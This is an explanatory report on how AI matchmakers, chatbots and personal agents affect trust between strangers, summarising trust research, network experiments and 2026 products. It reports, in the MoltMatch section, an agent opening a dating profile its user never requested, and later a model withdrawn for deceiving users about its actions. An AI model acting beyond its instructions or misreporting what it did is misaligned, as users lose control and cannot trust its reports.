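# What happens to trust between people when AI agents broker their relationships

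## What social trust is and what brokers do

Social trust, or generalised trust, is the expectation that people in general, including strangers, will behave decently. It matters whenever someone buys from an unknown seller, takes in a lodger or goes on a date with a person no friend has met. Because dealing with strangers is difficult, people often use a broker, a third party through whom otherwise unconnected people or groups meet, communicate or deal. Mutual friends, matchmakers and letting agents act as brokers, and AI systems now do some of this work too. They pick whom people meet and draft the messages people send each other, and sometimes two people's AI systems exchange messages before the people do. Most research on trust and on brokers is older than these systems, but its concepts are useful for studying how they affect people's trust in one another.

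### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

*Trust in Social Relations*, a review of the sociological literature by Schilke, Reimann and Cook, defines trust as the willingness to become vulnerable to someone whose actions one does not control, on the presumption that this person will act in one's interest. Trusting someone raises both what a person can gain from the other's conduct and what they can lose. *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a theatregoer who asks the stranger in the next seat to watch a coat during a trip to the restroom. The theatregoer is better off for having asked if the stranger watches the coat, but would have done better to take it along if the stranger walks away with it.

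Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. A stranger asked to watch your coat is trustworthy if they actually watch it. People can trust someone who isn't trustworthy, so a broker that brings strangers together could make them more willing to trust each other without making any of them more trustworthy, as a confidence trickster's accomplice does.

Particular trust is trust in a specific person, based on what one knows of that person. Schilke and colleagues describe three kinds of information that people use to form it: how the other person behaved in past dealings, how much that person stands to gain from future ones, and what the wider network of acquaintances knows. People have to rely on social trust when they have none of this information. The two are ends of a scale, with trust in categories of people, such as coworkers or members of one's own church, in between. Most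 trust is also limited to certain matters, so someone may trust a neighbour with money but not with a child.

Assurance is confidence that someone will behave well because a guarantee or penalty makes misbehaviour against that person's interest, whatever their character. For example, someone who leaves a coat at a cloakroom that pays for lost property may have no opinion about the attendant's honesty. The distinction between assurance and trust comes from Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*.

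Scholars disagree about where to draw the line between trust and assurance. On the "encapsulated interest" account, which Schilke and colleagues consider the most developed theory of particular trust, A trusts B because B wants the relationship to continue and so has a reason to look after A's interests. Yamagishi and Yamagishi would count much of that as assurance, since it rests on B's incentives. The dispute is partly about words, but the distinction matters in practice because confidence that rests on a penalty should disappear when the penalty does, while confidence in someone's character may survive. An app that checks identities, holds deposits and bans offenders supplies assurance. Its users may also come to trust one another, or, as one theory has it, assurance may displace trust.

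### How researchers measure them

Researchers usually measure social trust with a single survey question, which *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* (Lin and Gelfand) traces to the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann in 1948. In the American version, respondents choose between saying that "most people can be trusted" and saying that one cannot be too careful with others. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of US adults who chose the trusting answer fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and was 34% again in 2023–24. Most of the period since 1972 predates AI brokers.

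The wording of the question greatly affects the answers. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for the same study reports that 55% of Americans gave the trusting answer in February 2025 when the alternative was that most people *cannot* be trusted. That is a difference of 21 points, compared with a fall of 12 points over the 46 years to 2018, so comparisons across time or place mean little unless the question stays the same. Even with the same wording, countries differ widely. In Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025), 83% of Swedes gave the trusting answer, compared with 14% of Turks.

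The standard experiment is the trust game. Player A decides whether to trust player B. If A declines, the game ends and both keep what they have. If A trusts B, B chooses whether to honour or abuse that trust. A does best if B honours it, worse by declining to trust, and worst if B abuses it. B earns more by abusing the trust than by honouring it. A purely self-interested B would therefore abuse it, and an A who foresaw this would never trust B.

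Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the best-known version, the investment game, in 1995. Each player starts with $10. A sends B any part of it, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and B returns as much or as little as B likes. If A sends *x* and B returns *y*, A ends with 10 − *x* + *y* dollars and B with 10 + 3*x* − *y*. Suppose A sends $4. B receives $12, so B has $22 and A has $6. If B returns $8, both finish with $14, and if B returns nothing, A loses $4. The game measures trust by how much A sends and trustworthiness by how much B returns.

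EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the experiment, gives the results for 32 pairs of students. Thirty of the 32 first movers sent money, $5.16 on average, although self-interested players are predicted to send nothing. They ended up about 50 cents worse off on average, but their results varied widely. Of the 28 second movers whose partner had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing and another twelve returned more than the partner had sent. Trusting a stranger was close to an even bet, and the first movers could not tell which kind of partner they had, which is information a broker offers to provide.

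The experimenters then gave new players a report on how the earlier pairs had behaved. First movers sent only slightly more, $5.36 on average, but got back $6.46, so they now made a profit on average. The rise in repayment was significant only at the 10% level, so it is only weak evidence that learning how others behaved can change how people treat a stranger who trusts them, as well as how much they trust.

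The experiment was designed to exclude assurance. Players were anonymous even to the experimenters and met only once, so nobody could build a reputation, sign a contract or threaten revenge. To study particular trust, researchers let the same two people play repeatedly. Yamagishi and colleagues describe one such study, in which the players alternated between the two roles. They trusted 83% of the time and honoured trust 89% of the time.

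Yamagishi and colleagues also designed a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, a player decides separately whether to cooperate and how much to let the outcome depend on the partner. Cautious players could cooperate while risking little, then risk more once their partner had cooperated too. Cooperation reached about 95% in some of the experiments, and the researchers concluded that cooperation leads to trust rather than the reverse. If they are right, people come to trust each other by taking small risks together, so it matters how many of those risks a broker removes.

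Assurance has no equally standard measure. Experimenters can add a contract or a penalty to a game, then remove it and see how much confidence is left. Schilke and colleagues report that such constraints foster trust in some studies and lower it in others, especially after the experimenter removes them. Researchers can also ask people in surveys how they prefer to deal with others. Yamagishi and Yamagishi surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents and found that the Americans trusted people in general more, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing through personal relations.

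That comparison points to a weakness in both main instruments. Lin and Gelfand argue that the survey question and the trust game measure only one kind of trust, a default belief in the goodness of unspecified strangers, which is typical of Western, educated and rich societies. Places where people rely on tight, committed relationships then appear to lack trust when they may only build it differently. The objection seems more damaging to comparisons between countries than to comparisons of the same people before and after some change, and a study of AI brokers would need the second kind.

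### The person in the middle

Suppose that Tom has a spare room and Ines needs one. They have never met, but both know Maya.

Maya might invite the two of them to supper and let them talk without her. Obstfeld (2005), in *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation*, calls this kind of broker the *tertius iungens*, Latin for "the third who joins". Or Maya might keep them apart and carry every message. She could tell Ines that several other people want the room, tell Tom that Ines is wavering, and take a fee from each. A broker who does this is the *tertius gaudens*, the third who profits, which Nooteboom (2006) translates as the "laughing third" in *Simmel's Treatise on the Triad (1908)*.

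The idea goes back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that a group of three allows for roles that a pair does not. *The social Theory of Georg Simmel* describes three roles for the third person, who can mediate for the good of the group, use the relationship between the other two for private advantage, or go further and divide them in order to rule. AcaWiki's *The triad* gives Simmel's example of a mediator, a child who holds a marriage together.

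Maya occupies the same position in the network at supper as when carrying messages, but behaves differently. Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis (2014), in *Brokerage as a process*, argue for studying position and conduct separately. *How Do Brokers Broker?* analyzed emails among employees of a medium-sized firm and found that brokers tended to stay in between when they dealt with colleagues outside their long-term relationships, and to put people directly in touch when they worked through long-term ties. The evidence comes from only one firm, but it suggests that brokers with a lasting stake in the people on both sides are more willing to let them talk to each other.

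What makes Maya useful is a gap. The American sociologist Ronald Burt calls it a structural hole: two people or groups have no direct tie, and someone with ties to both can span the space between them. The groups may well know of each other. They are just busy with their own affairs. Burt (2000), in *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, identifies two advantages for the person who spans the hole. One is information, since the broker hears early about what goes on in both groups. The other is control, since the broker has a disproportionate say in whose interests the meeting serves, and can pass on information that is accurate, vague or distorted as it suits. Burt illustrates the point with two people who have seven contacts each. The contacts of one all sit within a single group, while the other's reach into three, and almost half of the indirect connections in the whole network run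 through that second person. (Burt's "constraint" index puts a number on how far a person's contacts duplicate one another.)

Closure is the opposite condition, in which a person's contacts also know one another. The sociologist James Coleman argued for it in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988). If Tom and Ines share a dozen friends, and Tom keeps the deposit without good reason, the friends will hear of it and think less of him. Tom knows this and is careful, and Ines can risk moving in because she knows that he knows it. Coleman's own example is the rotating credit association, whose members all pay into a pot and take it home in turn. A member who collects early could disappear with the money, so the arrangement works only among people who can hold one another to account. Coleman wrote, in a passage that Burt quotes, "Reputation cannot arise in an open structure".

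However, a good part of what closure provides is assurance, in the sense above, because Tom behaves well for fear of what the friends would think. Burt also reports that closure is associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust, presumably because a tight circle passes on slander as efficiently as fair complaints.

Brokers and closure are also in tension. Once Tom and Ines know each other well, they no longer need Maya. A friend will usually be glad of that, but a broker who earns a living from fees has some reason to regret it.

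### How an AI system brokers

An AI system can take over Maya's part in three ways, and they leave Tom and Ines with quite different evidence about each other.

A broker can choose who meets. For example, a service ranks the available rooms and puts Tom's at the top of Ines's list, and the two then write, talk and judge for themselves. A broker can also write or edit what one person says to the other. If Ines asks an assistant to make a message to Tom warmer, Tom cannot tell how much of the warmth is hers. Finally, a broker can act in a person's place. An AI agent, a system that takes actions for its user such as sending messages or making bookings, might settle the rent with Tom or with his own agent. An AI twin is a more ambitious kind of agent that imitates a particular person and converses as that person would. Letting an agent decide or speak for a person in dealings with someone else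 is called delegation. After a fully delegated negotiation, Tom may have learned a good deal about Ines's agent but almost nothing about Ines.

One service can do all of these at once. The operator, the company that runs the AI broker and sets its aims, decides whether the broker brings people together and then steps aside or stays between them.

A human matchmaker works under social pressures that an AI one mostly escapes. Research by Nir Halevy and colleagues, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), found that the way people broker affects how much others trust and respect them. The village matchmaker lives among the couples, arranges a modest number of marriages and has to face the families when one goes wrong. Neighbours can gossip, and a few bad matches may end the business. An AI broker can serve millions of people who do not know one another, so those it serves badly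 may never learn of each other's experiences, and the software has no standing in the community to lose. Its operator does have a reputation, and faces reviews, competitors and courts, but these are checks on a company rather than on a neighbour. Human matchmakers also have drawbacks, since they may play favourites or repeat secrets, and can introduce people only to others within reach.

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what AI brokers will do to trust. There are five main positions:

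- AI brokers help strangers trust each other, by vetting both sides and giving people good experiences with others they would never have met or dared to deal with.
- Brokered relationships build less trust, because people who rely on the broker's guarantee do not find out how the other person behaves without it.
- Speaking through an agent makes people trust each other less, since the listener can no longer tell what the speaker meant or whether the speaker took any trouble.
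- Gossip, the evaluative talk about absent people through which communities punish bad conduct, enforces norms less well when agents carry it.
- The broker gains power and its users grow dependent, as more and more of their dealings with one another come to run through a company that profits from staying in the middle.

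## What AI matchmakers and personal agents do today

By December 2026, people can use AI systems that choose whom they meet, write what they send each other, or act in their place. The specialised matchmakers are small companies, most of which operate in a few American cities. General assistants that can email other people for their users are much more widely available. Usage figures are scarce, and the main one, a count of first dates, comes from the company that arranges the dates. None of the companies behind these systems has measured whether the people they connect trust one another more or less as a result, or whether using the systems changes how people regard strangers in general.

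### Matchmakers that arrange the date

Dating apps have ranked profiles for years but left the browsing to users, and several newer services remove that step. On Known, an AI voice calls each new user and interviews them for about half an hour. According to Song (2026), in *AI Dating App*, the questions range from jobs and hobbies to past relationships and religious views, and the software analyses hesitations, intonation and laughter as well as the answers. The user then uploads photos and waits for a match. If both people accept, they pay a $15 fee, and the app picks a time and books a restaurant. They can't message each other until the morning of the date.

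A Known user therefore goes to dinner with very little first-hand evidence about the other person. On an ordinary app, the pair might have spent a week writing to each other, a small risk that can help people decide whether to take larger ones. Known replaces those messages with its own judgement. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes Marie Lansley, a user in San Francisco who was matched weeks after her interview and received a written summary of why she and her match might suit each other. He was not her type, and she was reluctant to pay $15 to meet him. Erica Solberg in San Diego had a better experience. Song reports that she and her first match had a lot in common, though she might have rejected him on another app, and that they met only once. She talked with her second match for four hours and saw him again. These two accounts do not show how Known's matches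 usually turn out.

Known's chief executive, Celeste Amadon, told Axios in *AI wants to be your wingman* that the service should feel like an introduction from a friend who understands you well but knows everyone in the city. The comparison fits the number of people the service can reach, but it fits less well for knowledge of those people, because a mutual friend has usually watched both of them for years and the software has only an interview with each.

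Amata, based in New York, also chooses the pair and plans the evening. Users who accept a pairing buy a $20 "date token", and anyone who cancels two dates in a row loses access to matching for a while. These rules give users assurance that their date will turn up, but no protection if that person behaves badly. Amata's spokesperson, Mandy Menaker, told Axios that the company coordinates about 2,000 first dates a month. This is the clearest usage figure from any of the AI matchmakers, but it is the company's own and does not show how many couples met a second time.

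Other services vary the same procedure. Joey AI, in southern California, has no app. It interviews people by phone, verifies them, shares photos and connects them by text message. After the introduction, users can go back to it for advice as they date. Fullerton (2026) notes in *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* that Wavelength, an Indian app, has an AI voice describe a match before the user sees any photos.

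Two of the most prominent projects are at an earlier stage. Bumble's chief executive, Whitney Wolfe Herd, told Axios that an AI assistant named Bee would arrive later in 2026. By mid-November Bumble had released other AI features, such as help building a profile, and had agreed to a $1.3 billion sale to the investment company Ithaca Holdings. It is unclear whether Bee has reached users. Overtone, a voice-based matchmaking service from Justin McLeod, founder of the dating app Hinge, had opened only a waitlist by August. *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (Fullerton, 2026) described a launch planned for later in the year in "select locations". By August Overtone had raised $18 million from investors including Match Group, which owns Hinge.

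### Chatbots that write the messages

Far more daters seem to use AI for writing than for matchmaking. *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that daters most commonly use AI to draft messages to possible partners and interpret the replies. One user, Lansley, alternates between ChatGPT and Claude for help starting conversations. Dating companies offer similar tools, and Hinge has AI conversation starters and feedback on profiles. But people can do this without a matchmaking company by copying a general chatbot's draft into a message.

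The daters in the story disagreed about how much AI use they would accept. One man could understand using AI for an opening line but would consider it a "small red flag" if it continued after that. One woman said she would rather get an AI-written goodbye than have someone disappear without a word. Another would not reply at all if she knew AI had written the messages. Their answers seem to depend partly on what the message is for, though these are only a few interviews. The story also cites a 2025 Pew survey in which half of US adults said AI will worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Neither the interviews nor this public forecast measures AI's effects on relationships.

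### Agents that meet before their users do

A more ambitious idea is to let software hold the first conversation. In April 2026 Wired reported on AI agents that interact with one another to find compatible friends, colleagues and partners for their users. Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, said that many people talk about online dating as labour and that she could understand the appeal of outsourcing it (Hindi, 2026, *Can AI improve your dating life?*). Pixel Societies and Cognibit are two projects of this type, and Cognibit's developers have published a description of how it works.

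*Cognibit* (Ye, Chen et al., 2026) describes a research platform that gives each user an AI twin. The software starts with a pool of about 200 people and removes most of them based on distance, life stage or stated preferences. The user's twin then has a short conversation with the twins of up to 20 of the remaining people, and the software shows the user the best five matches. The user decides whether to meet any of them.

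For two users *a* and *b*, the platform computes compatibility as a weighted sum of five scores:

C(*a*, *b*) = 0.30 × personality alignment + 0.25 × conversation quality + 0.20 × shared interests + 0.15 × emotional resonance + 0.10 × interaction patterns

Suppose a pair scores 0.8 for personality, 0.6 for conversation, 0.5 for interests, 0.4 for emotional resonance and 0.7 for interaction patterns. The weighted total is 0.24 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.07, or 0.62.

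Ye and colleagues used a different rule to rank candidates in their tests. Each candidate first gets a profile score, *s*, based 60% on similarity of personality, 25% on overlap of interests, and the rest on a bonus for diversity and for a fuller profile. The twins then exchange three turns of conversation, which the software rates as *b*, and the final score is 0.7*s* + 0.3*b*. The conversation can change the ranking. For example, a candidate with a profile score of 0.8 and a conversation score of 0.5 gets 0.71, while one with 0.7 and 0.9 gets 0.76. But similarity of personality alone determines 42% of the final score (0.7 × 0.6), compared with 30% for the conversation.

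The researchers compared the results with simpler methods by having another AI model rate the recommendations from 1 to 5. Five people picked at random averaged 2.21, the best five by profile score 2.82, and the five chosen after the twins had talked 3.08. Most of the gain came from comparing profiles. The candidates were profiles from a research dataset and the judge was a language model, so the test did not measure whether real people would get on. Other researchers have tested that, and a later section covers their work.

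Ye and colleagues report results for some users, but these come from a pilot of an earlier version, CogniPair. Twenty people in one city took part for 14 days and were each paid $200. Eight of them had a total of 18 in-person meetings, six of which went badly. Four people never engaged with the system. The researchers confirmed 11 meetings with location data and relied on participants' reports for the other seven. They did not track whether any relationships lasted.

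The pilot does not show that the twins caused those 18 meetings. It had no control group, and recruiters found three quarters of the participants through anxiety support groups. The platform also included a game meant to bring players to the same places by having them fight over territory on a map of the real city. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that people who received random profiles might have arranged meetings just as often. The game made players' movements predictable enough to lead to a privacy incident that the researchers call "stalking-adjacent".

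The pilot's closest evidence on trust came from participants' comments. They expressed more trust when they could read their twins' conversations and see how the software had arrived at a score. This was trust in the matching software, and a person might have complete confidence in the score but still be wary of the stranger they are matched with.

### The MoltMatch case

Cognibit's participants had signed up to have a twin speak for them, but in February 2026 a student found that his agent was looking for dates without being asked.

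The agent was OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. A user installs it, connects it to an AI model and instructs it through a chat app such as WhatsApp. Ma (2026) explains in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* that it can then manage a calendar, shop, read files, write emails and send messages. Moltbook, a discussion site for these agents, had about 150,000 of them by the end of January, though Ma cautions that people may have written or prompted some of its most sensational posts. Programmers then built a dating site for agents, Moltmatch.com, and the company Nectar AI made its own version, Moltmatch.xyz, where agents dealt with one another to find partners for their users.

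The Star's *Hot bots*, an AFP report, describes Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California who installed OpenClaw as an assistant. To explore what it could do, he told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. The agent created a MoltMatch profile for him and began screening potential dates. The profile portrayed him as someone who would build you an AI tool because you had mentioned a problem, then take you for a midnight ride to see the city lights. Luo was looking for love, but the profile had not yet brought him a match, and he said it "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

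Luo told the agent to join platforms without specifying which, but he never asked for a dating profile. By his account, the agent seems to have interpreted a vague instruction more broadly than he meant, rather than defied an order. A human assistant given the same instruction would probably have checked with him before setting up a dating profile.

A person, rather than an AI agent, probably caused the site's other scandal. AFP found that the third "most wanted" profile on Moltmatch.xyz, named June Wu, used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, without her consent. Chong had no AI agent, did not use dating apps and wanted the profile taken down. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a human had likely linked an agent to a fake X account that carried Chong's photos. His reason was that agents on the site can only swipe, match, message and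 tip.

That list is not quite complete if Luo's agent also opened a profile, so Chun's argument does not settle the matter. AFP got no response from Nectar AI, the site or X. Still, Chun's explanation is likelier, because people were making fake dating profiles from stolen photos long before agents existed. If he is right, a person supplied the false identity and the agent used it to court people.

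June Wu, a woman who did not exist, had nine matches on a site where agents do the screening. It seems that nine agents, or the people behind them, accepted her. Someone who discovers such a deception also has trouble knowing whom to blame. David Krueger of the University of Montreal raised this problem with AFP, asking whether the agent misbehaved because of its design or because its user told it to.

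### Assistants with access to their users' messages

OpenClaw appealed mainly to enthusiasts who were willing to install it and accept the security risks. The large AI companies have since released agents for a much wider public.

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, for adults in the United States in September 2026. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that it can send emails, book travel and fill in forms for users and, in Meta's words, "negotiate on their behalf". If Ines from the previous section had Muse, it could presumably negotiate the rent with Tom. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written that everyone will have an agent working round the clock to improve their relationships, among other things.

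OpenAI released its agents, called Dots, later the same month to subscribers on more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and began offering them in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a request, within the accounts its user has connected.

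Both products appear inside messaging apps. Since late October, people have been able to text their Dot through iMessage or RCS, the standard replacing SMS (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent*). People can message Muse in WhatsApp, and TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* describes it helping Instagram users catch up on memes and plan trips. In each of these cases, users are talking to their own agent, which does not join their conversations with friends.

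A trial by the technology journalist Casey Newton, summarised in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), shows more clearly how a Dot deals with other people. Newton's Dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered questions from a bookkeeper and drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy. The same product may therefore both write for its user and act in the user's place. These were business dealings, and the example closest to personal life in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is a Dot that notices a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps its user rearrange the shifts.

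A volunteer who receives a new shift might want to know whether the organiser chose it or only the software did. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists the review and approval of actions among its safeguards, and in another of OpenAI's examples, the Dot starts a refund request only after the user agrees. This helps users keep control, but the recipient can't see whether anyone looked at the message before it was sent.

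Approval also depends on the agent telling its user truthfully what it has done. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI said Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better aligned.

OpenAI uses a test called LifeVal to measure how well its agents handle everyday tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. An agent can do all of these well without anyone having asked the people it dealt with what they thought of the experience.

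## The case that AI brokers help strangers trust each other

Optimists argue that people could trust many more strangers than they ever meet, and that software can introduce them. Tom might get on well with hundreds of possible lodgers in the city, but he hears only about those whom Maya and his other friends know. An AI broker could search the whole city, introduce him to Ines, whom he would otherwise not have met, and then step back. They also argue that if Ines turns out to be an honest lodger, Tom will have a little more reason to think well of the next stranger, and that someone who has many such experiences may come to trust people more in general.

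### The cost of finding a stranger to trust

Network sociologists have an explanation for why socially distant people never meet. *Revisiting Economic Action and Social Structure* (Volvovsky, 2020) sets out the view that reputations matter mainly among people who share acquaintances, because socially distant people are hard to find and there is little reason to trust them. Human brokers make people easier to find only within their own circles, so a newcomer with few friends gets little help from them.

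Screening software could save people a lot of time. Suppose Ines is looking for a room, one landlord in forty would suit her, and each viewing takes two hours. If she picks landlords at random, she will need forty viewings on average, or eighty hours. If a service screens them so that one in four suits her, she will need only four viewings on average, or eight hours, even though most of the landlords it suggests still won't suit her.

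In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, imagines "background networking", in which AI connects people who ought to know each other, "perhaps even before they know to go looking". It expects these connections to lead to trade and coalitions.

Economists have raised two doubts about how much people would gain from easier search, one of which concerns accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) compares meeting a few candidates in person with having AI twins search a much larger pool. In the model, each twin copies its owner's personality with random errors, and the software picks the candidate whose twin is closest to the user's own. Liang calculates how many in-person meetings are enough to beat the AI search, no matter how large its pool.

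The other doubt is congestion. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) says the gains might disappear once everyone's agent is searching. Most first messages on dating sites already go unanswered, according to *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), because users give most of their attention to people more sought after than themselves. Agents can send more messages without making anyone more willing to reply. Congestion should be less of a problem for a service such as Known, which proposes one match and asks both people.

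### Bots that changed who dealt with whom

An introduction helps only if the two people then treat each other decently. The best evidence that software can encourage this comes from experiments in which it changed who was linked to whom in a group of people playing for money. Neither of the two main experiments, from 2020 and 2023, used a language model.

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) recruited 1,024 people online and put them in groups of 16. Each player began with $1 and links to four or five others, called neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, a player could cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents, or defect and pay nothing. A player with five cooperating neighbours earned 25 cents by cooperating and 50 cents by defecting. Players then saw what their neighbours had done, and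 a randomly chosen 5% of pairs got the chance to make or break a link.

In most groups, each player also had a link to a bot, a simple program that played the game. In nearly every version, the bot always cooperated. In three versions, it also offered its human neighbour an extra chance to change a link, which the neighbour could decline. Eight groups played each version.

| Extra choice that the bots offered | Players cooperating at the start | Players cooperating at the end |
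|---|---|---|
| None (no bots) | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Make or break a link chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Make a link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Break a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Without bots, cooperation fell, as it usually does in these games. Bots that cooperated but offered no choices made little difference. Bots that helped people leave defectors raised cooperation by 19 points, although these groups happened to start lowest, which gave them the most room to rise. These bots also worked when players knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them.

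Much of the benefit seems to come from letting people change partners more often. Bots that offered links at random kept cooperation steady, while cooperation fell 29 points in groups without bots. Choosing the links more cleverly added another 18 points.

The bots that only made introductions failed. They connected defectors to cooperators, who stopped cooperating once more people were exploiting them. This is a problem for the optimistic position, which relies on introductions.

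In a further eight groups, a single bot with five links did better by making introductions later. It dropped neighbours who defected and sought out cooperators. It then offered these cooperators the chance to cut their links to defectors, and introduced them to someone new only when all their neighbours were cooperating. Cooperation improved, and introductions eventually made up more than half of the bot's interventions. The bot moved to the edge of the network. Shirado and Christakis have described their aim as AI that can "help humans to help themselves", and of their bots, this one comes closest to a broker that steps back.

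### A planner trained to recommend links

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used software that learned its own strategy. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, trained a neural network by trial and error on simulated players modelled on the behaviour of real ones. The resulting "social planner" had data on the whole network of players and everyone's last move. After each round it recommended links to make or break, and players could refuse. The groups again had 16 players and the same payoffs, but the game lasted 15 rounds.

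At the start, 69.5% of players cooperated. By the last round, the average had risen to 77.7% in the 13 groups with the trained planner. It had fallen to 42.8% in groups whose links never changed, 57.0% in groups given random recommendations, and 61.2% in groups given a rule based on Shirado and Christakis's work that separated cooperators from defectors. A strategy similar to that rule had raised cooperation in the earlier experiment, so its success may depend on details such as the length of the game.

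The trained planner almost always recommended links between two cooperators and recommended breaking links between two defectors. It sent the average defector 1.4 suggestions per round to link with a cooperator in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four, when it also suggested cutting more links between defectors and cooperators. Defectors tended to end up at the edge of the network with only a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

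McKee and colleagues then turned this strategy into a simple rule. When a cooperator and a defector had a link, the rule recommended cutting it 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. The rule worked about as well as the neural network in 14 new groups. The researchers also tried planners that gave people just as many links, or as many as possible, regardless of how anyone behaved. Cooperation fell under both, so a broker that adds links indiscriminately could do harm.

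The trained planner's results are also encouraging because most people cooperated even though defectors never earned less than cooperators on average. Under the bots that helped people leave defectors, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors, so players had a selfish reason to cooperate, which is close to assurance. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity may explain why people cooperated under the planner without that incentive.

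AI matchmakers work under different conditions. McKee and colleagues trained their planner to increase the players' money and make good recommendations, both of which they could measure, and nobody profited from making the links. Known and Amata charge for each date, so they earn money whether or not the couple goes on to trust each other. The planner also had an exact record of who had cooperated, whereas Known has to judge people from an interview and some photos.

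Cooperation is also not the same as trust, since a player may cooperate because everyone else does and still expect little of them. Neither experiment removed the software partway through to see whether people kept cooperating without it. Even the single bot at the edge of the network kept making suggestions. Evidence about lasting ties has to come from other sources, such as LinkedIn's recommended contacts and couples who met through apps, which a later section covers.

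More recent work has extended the method without answering these questions. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to divide resources among people in a repeated trust game. The planner temporarily gave defectors less, which changed people's incentives but not their links. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) applies a similar planner to larger networks, but with simulated players. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis show mathematically that cooperation can be highest when agents make up an intermediate share of a network.

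In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), researchers had language models play a network cooperation game and told them that their neighbours were human. Because the models were players rather than brokers, the experiment can show how closely their choices resemble people's, but not whether they would make good brokers.

### Ratings and strangers who seem different

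Outside a laboratory, people rarely see how a stranger treated the last person they dealt with, so they usually rely on ratings instead. Optimists hope ratings can also help people trust those who are unlike themselves.

*Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users* (Abrahao, Parigi and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a version of the investment game, for which 8,906 Airbnb users signed up. Each participant had 100 credits to keep or divide among five strangers, who could supposedly return some of what they received. The strangers' profiles showed their age, gender, marital status and home state, along with a star rating and a number of reviews. The researchers invented the profiles so they could control how many of the four traits each stranger shared with the participant.

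When the strangers had similar reputations, participants sent fewer credits to those who were less like them. But when a stranger who differed on all four traits had a better reputation than the others, participants sent that person about 15 credits more than they sent the one who matched them on all four. Similarly, across a million requests to stay on Airbnb, guests and hosts differed more in age and gender when the host had better ratings and more reviews. Hosts with many reviews but low ratings did not show the same increase, so it may not be just a result of well-rated hosts attracting more guests of every kind.

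Bruno Abrahao told Stanford News (2017) that platforms can build tools that "make markets fairer, especially to users from underrepresented minorities". The experiment does not establish this, because the profiles did not show race, and Abrahao and colleagues acknowledge that race could have a larger effect than the traits they tested. *Tackling Peer-to-Peer Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* also warns that ratings often inherit the biases of the people who give them, and can then reinforce those biases.

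Ratings also increased trust less among risk-averse participants, who sent the well-rated stranger about 4 to 8 credits less than the least cautious participants did. Because the strangers did not exist, the experiment shows that ratings can make people more trusting, but not that the people with good ratings deserved that trust.

A much larger experiment found no benefit from ratings. In *Can Social Networks Substitute for Reputation Systems?*, Holtz, Dow and Aral (2026) studied "Rialto", their pseudonym for a large social network's local marketplace for things such as furniture, clothes and cars. Between December 2017 and February 2018, the company let buyers and sellers rate each other in 25 US states before 24 others. Ratings had no statistically significant effect on the number of visitors, items for sale or conversations between buyers and sellers, or on reports of bad behaviour. The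 estimates for activity were fairly precise. For conversations, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8% to a rise of 1.1%.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that buyers did not need ratings because they could already see a seller's real account and any mutual friends. If they are right, an AI broker could help two strangers trust each other by showing them their mutual friends. But this would help newcomers and people with few friends the least, even though they have the most to gain from a broker that searches widely.

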